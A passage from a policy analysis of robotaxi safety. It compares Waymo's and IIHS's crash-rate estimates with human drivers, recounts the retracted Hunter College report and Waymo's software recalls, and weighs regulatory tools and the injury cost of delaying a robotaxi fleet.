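| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
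| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 93% lower than the rate for human drivers, and its rate with cyclists was 86% lower.

The human rates take more work to calculate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and traffic counts from the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways. They then make two adjustments:

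1. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them.
2. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so Waymo gives each part of a county the same weight as it has in Waymo's own driving.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but they tend to make human drivers look worse. Without the first, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

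Differences in the human rate also explain most of the variation in Waymo's advantage between cities. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. But the human rate it compares them with is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles.

### An outside check

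The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered four cities from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles.

Robotaxi companies had to report bumps to NHTSA that most drivers would never report to the police. Researchers therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed, which involved several companies, met that standard.

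Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. They hit another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did.

The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, because it relies on the company's mileage figures and crash descriptions. On its safety page, Waymo also quotes IIHS's chief research officer praising the company's openness with data. But the researchers built their own benchmark for human drivers.

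The two estimates of the reduction in injury crashes are almost the same, although they are based on very different crash rates. IIHS's human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo used. IIHS did not add unreported crashes, and it covered the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive.

Even if we compare the higher injury rate that Waymo reports for itself with IIHS's lower human rate, which is unfair to Waymo, Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. But any estimate of how many injuries robotaxis prevent depends heavily on which human rate is used.

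Empty cars also improve Waymo's record. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. If those crashes had injured people as often as the ones with passengers did, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 39% higher, and its advantage would have been 74% instead of 81%. Having no driver to injure is a real benefit, though robotaxis offset some of it if they add traffic by driving empty.

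### What the crash rates leave open

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. IIHS's data imply that human drivers are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on these kinds of streets. An opinion piece in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars in 220 million miles and noted that nobody had blamed Waymo for either. At the human rate, there would have been nearly five over that distance. The lower count is encouraging, but human drivers would still have about a one-in-seven chance of two or fewer. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to publish a separate result for deaths.

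Neither comparison covers freeways, where California stopped Waymo's service in November. Waymo's data, which end before the company opened in Denver, also include little or no driving in snow.

San Francisco is the closest match so far to Boston or New York. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, though 76% fewer injury crashes. In *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, Nessen (2026) reports that Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, warned against extrapolating the company's record from one place to another and said the company could not be certain of the benefit in New York. His colleague Matthew Walsh had been less cautious when he likened Boston to the cities Waymo already served.

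Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how safe its competitors are. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists ten crashes by Zoox's cars that a person would probably have reported to the police, but without Zoox's mileage, its crash rate could be very low or very high.

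Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Robotaxis mostly compete with professional drivers, who might be safer than drivers overall. Researchers in New York tried to make the comparison with professional drivers in 2026, but their first attempt was badly wrong.

### The Hunter College report and its retraction

In July 2026 a Hunter College transport research programme led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, published a report with Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, put Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at one and a half times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, and its Bay Area rate at more than three times.

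The researchers also found that Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes of all kinds than the city's for-hire vehicles. That result was based on far more crashes than the alarming one that made the headlines.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is based on three crashes in 220 million miles, and the for-hire rate on 16 in 1.75 billion. Miller (2026) describes one of Waymo's three in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when someone driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have equaled the for-hire rate of about 0.009 per million miles. The researchers themselves wrote that the data could not rule out similar rates.

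A bigger problem was that, for taxis and Ubers, the researchers used the city's category of "critical injury", which covers immediate threats to life and probable long-term disability. This is much narrower than the usual definition of a serious injury. City Journal pointed out that 15 of the for-hire fleet's 16 fatal or serious crashes were fatal. For all vehicles in the city, the figure was about one in 13.

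At the same ratio, for-hire vehicles would have had roughly 190 serious or fatal crashes and a rate about eight times Waymo's. That correction is rough and comes from a supporter of robotaxis, but it shows how much the definition affected the comparison.

After Waymo objected to the analysis, the researchers retracted it, citing "data discrepancies" in the city's crash figures and problems with its definitions. Their revised report found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Schwartz, who had just co-written a novel about terrorists hijacking self-driving cars, conceded that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound". He had also taken about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco and "felt completely safe".

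The revised comparison is more relevant to New York than a comparison with average drivers, but it still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York. Testing in New York would help, which is a good reason to renew Waymo's testing permit. However, tests with specialists aboard could provide only part of the answer.

The researchers kept their warning about congestion. In California, Waymo drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. Replacing the New York cars one for one with Waymo's would therefore add about 15% to the fleet's mileage. The increase could be larger, because Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked, and Manhattan has few places to park. City Journal replied that robotaxis would drive fewer empty miles in a denser city, where the next passenger is usually closer. Both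 effects are plausible, and nobody has measured their net effect in New York.

### Safety research as a lobbying tool

In September Waymo announced that its cars had spared "at least 841 people" an injury. It estimated how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, subtracted its own, and assumed at least one injured person per crash. This treats every Waymo mile, including those driven without passengers, as a replacement for a mile of human driving. It also uses Waymo's high estimate of the human injury-crash rate. IIHS's rates over the same distance would give about 330.

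Opponents use numbers selectively too. Witherite Law, a firm that represents people injured in crashes, promoted the Hunter researchers' original finding as coming from "an independent academic study". The researchers had used the same finding to urge New York's legislators to slow down. Oregon's legislature received a sceptical Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026), as testimony. The state's robotaxi bill later failed, but there is no evidence that the article changed any votes.

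Unions also object to robotaxis on safety grounds. Bill Davis of the Teamsters told Axios that D.C.'s bill would come at the expense of professional drivers and "anyone else who wants safer streets". The published crash rates for Waymo don't support that claim. The failures that those rates leave out give unions a stronger safety argument.

### Failures that crash rates miss

Waymo's crash data include a robotaxi stopped in the road only if something hits it, so they leave out most cases of robotaxis blocking fire engines, as well as the cars stranded in San Francisco's blackout. They also exclude dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody.

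Recalls are a better record of those failures. The Next Web counted Waymo's June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, and two more followed in November.

| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2,895 in the later investigation | Passing stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
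| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to follow hand signals at intersections |

The school-bus problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Cars would slow or stop for a bus and then drive past it while its red lights were flashing. Waymo released a correction on 5 November and reported that no collisions had occurred.

A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

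CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo's cars had also entered freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the Bay Area before the June recall, sometimes after passing signs marking the ramp as closed. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

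Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company does not have a final fix yet.

The hand-signal recall did involve a collision. A Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had updated the whole fleet before it filed the recall.

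A robotaxi company can correct thousands of cars with one software update, which nobody can do with human drivers, but an update can also introduce the same error in all of those cars. Human drivers illegally pass school buses too, but they don't all start at once. The school-bus and construction-zone failures show why regulators need to check each correction after the company installs it, rather than rely on the company's assurances.

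The crash results still stand despite these failures. If Waymo's cars had often injured people while passing school buses, those injuries would appear in the company's rate for city streets. But the published comparison excludes freeways, so it would not show injuries from the freeway failures. A regulator who relied only on that comparison would have seen no warning before November.

### What each tool of oversight could catch

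California requires new companies to drive 50,000 supervised miles. At the injury-crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers, an average driver would have 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, so a clean record would prove almost nothing about injuries. Even with no injury crashes, a company would need about 800,000 miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer of them than the average driver. At IIHS's lower rate for human drivers, it would need two million.

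Supervised miles are better at showing whether a car can cope with local conditions, such as trolley crossings or snow. They would not have caught the school-bus problem, which an update introduced years after Waymo's first service opened. Requiring companies to repeat certain tests after major updates might have caught it. One simple test could be to park a school bus with its lights flashing and send cars towards it.

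Federal reports cover crashes, as did the notice requirement in D.C.'s bill, so neither would necessarily have revealed a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone. Reports of traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles could show a pattern before somebody gets hurt. But a company may not notice its own mistakes, or may describe them vaguely, so school districts and fire departments should also be able to file reports.

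**Data access.** Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month by location, and to say whether a person was supervising. They also want NHTSA to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions. These rules would cost companies little and could make it possible to identify an operator whose cars crash much more than Waymo's, which is nearly impossible today. Open Plans asks for more data in *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, and City Journal, which attacked Open Plans' research, agrees that more is needed.

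A stop order can limit the damage from a safety problem, but only after someone has found it. California restricted Waymo's freeway service two days after the three incidents on 9 November. Waymo filed its federal recall eight days after that, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. A slower procedure, like the one in D.C.'s May bill, could have left the cars on freeways much longer.

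A fleet cap limits the disruption if a fault freezes every car at once, since 200 cars will block fewer streets than 2,000, but it doesn't make any car safer. A cap that rises when a company meets set targets also gives the city some leverage, but the targets have to be achievable. At 100 miles a day per car, a fleet of 200 would need almost 19 years without a fatal crash to show from local data alone that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. A cap that never rises mostly protects drivers' work and limits traffic.

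Other rules have less to do with safety. A human-share rule mainly protects drivers' work and the platforms that already have drivers. High fixed fees, like those in the first D.C. bill, mainly protect rich companies from smaller competitors.

A rule requiring a safety operator is harder to classify. An attentive operator could have stopped for the school buses and moved a stalled car out of a fire engine's way, which is a good reason to require one during testing. But people lose attention when they supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene, and a permanent requirement, like the one proposed in Boston, mainly protects drivers' jobs.

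New Jersey's sensor requirement could make cars safer, and it would also remove Tesla as a competitor, because Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether they crash more often than Waymo's, because Tesla doesn't publish their mileage. If New Jersey required that data, it could judge Tesla by its crash rate rather than by which sensors its cars use.

### What a year's delay costs

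Suppose a city delays a fleet of 200 robotaxis that would each have driven 100 miles a day:

200 × 100 × 365 = 7.3 million miles a year.

At Waymo's published rates, human drivers would have 27.5 injury crashes over that distance (7.3 × 3.77) and robotaxis 4.9 (7.3 × 0.67). The delay would therefore lead to 22.6 more injury crashes a year, about 1.5 of which would involve a serious injury or a death. At IIHS's rates, the total falls from 22.6 to 8.8.

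Both results assume that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or walked, although Anthony Perez, Waymo's policy manager for the north-east, told Streetsblog (2026) that the company wants to get people out of their own cars. Robotaxis also drive more empty miles than Ubers do. The table uses the Hunter researchers' mileage figures to allow for these extra miles.

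| Human driving that 7.3 million robotaxi miles replace | Injury crashes avoided, Waymo's rates | Injury crashes avoided, IIHS's rates |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of miles | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| Uber trips for all the passengers | 19.1 | 7.4 |
| Uber trips for half the passengers | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| None | −4.9 | −2.0 |

In the last row, robotaxis add to the number of injuries, because even a very safe car crashes sometimes. They reduce injuries overall as long as they replace human driving equal to about 18% of their own mileage at Waymo's rates, or 19% at IIHS's. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall. Waymo understates its case, since its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles of human driving they replaced.

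The calculation also assumes that the cars would be as safe in the new city as in the old ones, that all 200 would be ready on the first day, and that the city's human drivers crash about as often as those in the studies. It leaves out freeways, blocked ambulances and any crashes that extra traffic causes among other drivers. It applies only to Waymo, because no other company's record supports a calculation like this.

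If half the passengers came from Uber, a 90-day delay would lead to between one and two additional injury crashes at most. Training fire crews and testing the cars on local streets could justify that delay. A three-year delay would lead to 8 to 21 additional injury crashes, and a city would need a much better reason for it.

The main other reason for delay is to protect drivers' income. In the earlier example of a 200-car fleet, where half the rides were new, drivers lost about $3 million a year even after finding other work. Delaying the fleet by a year would spare them that loss but lead to roughly three to seven more injury crashes, most of them minor. The city could instead let the robotaxis in and pay drivers the $3 million from a fee on robotaxi rides. At Waymo's usual number of rides per car, the fee would be about $2.30 a ride, more than twice the highest fee Atlanta's drivers have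 asked for.
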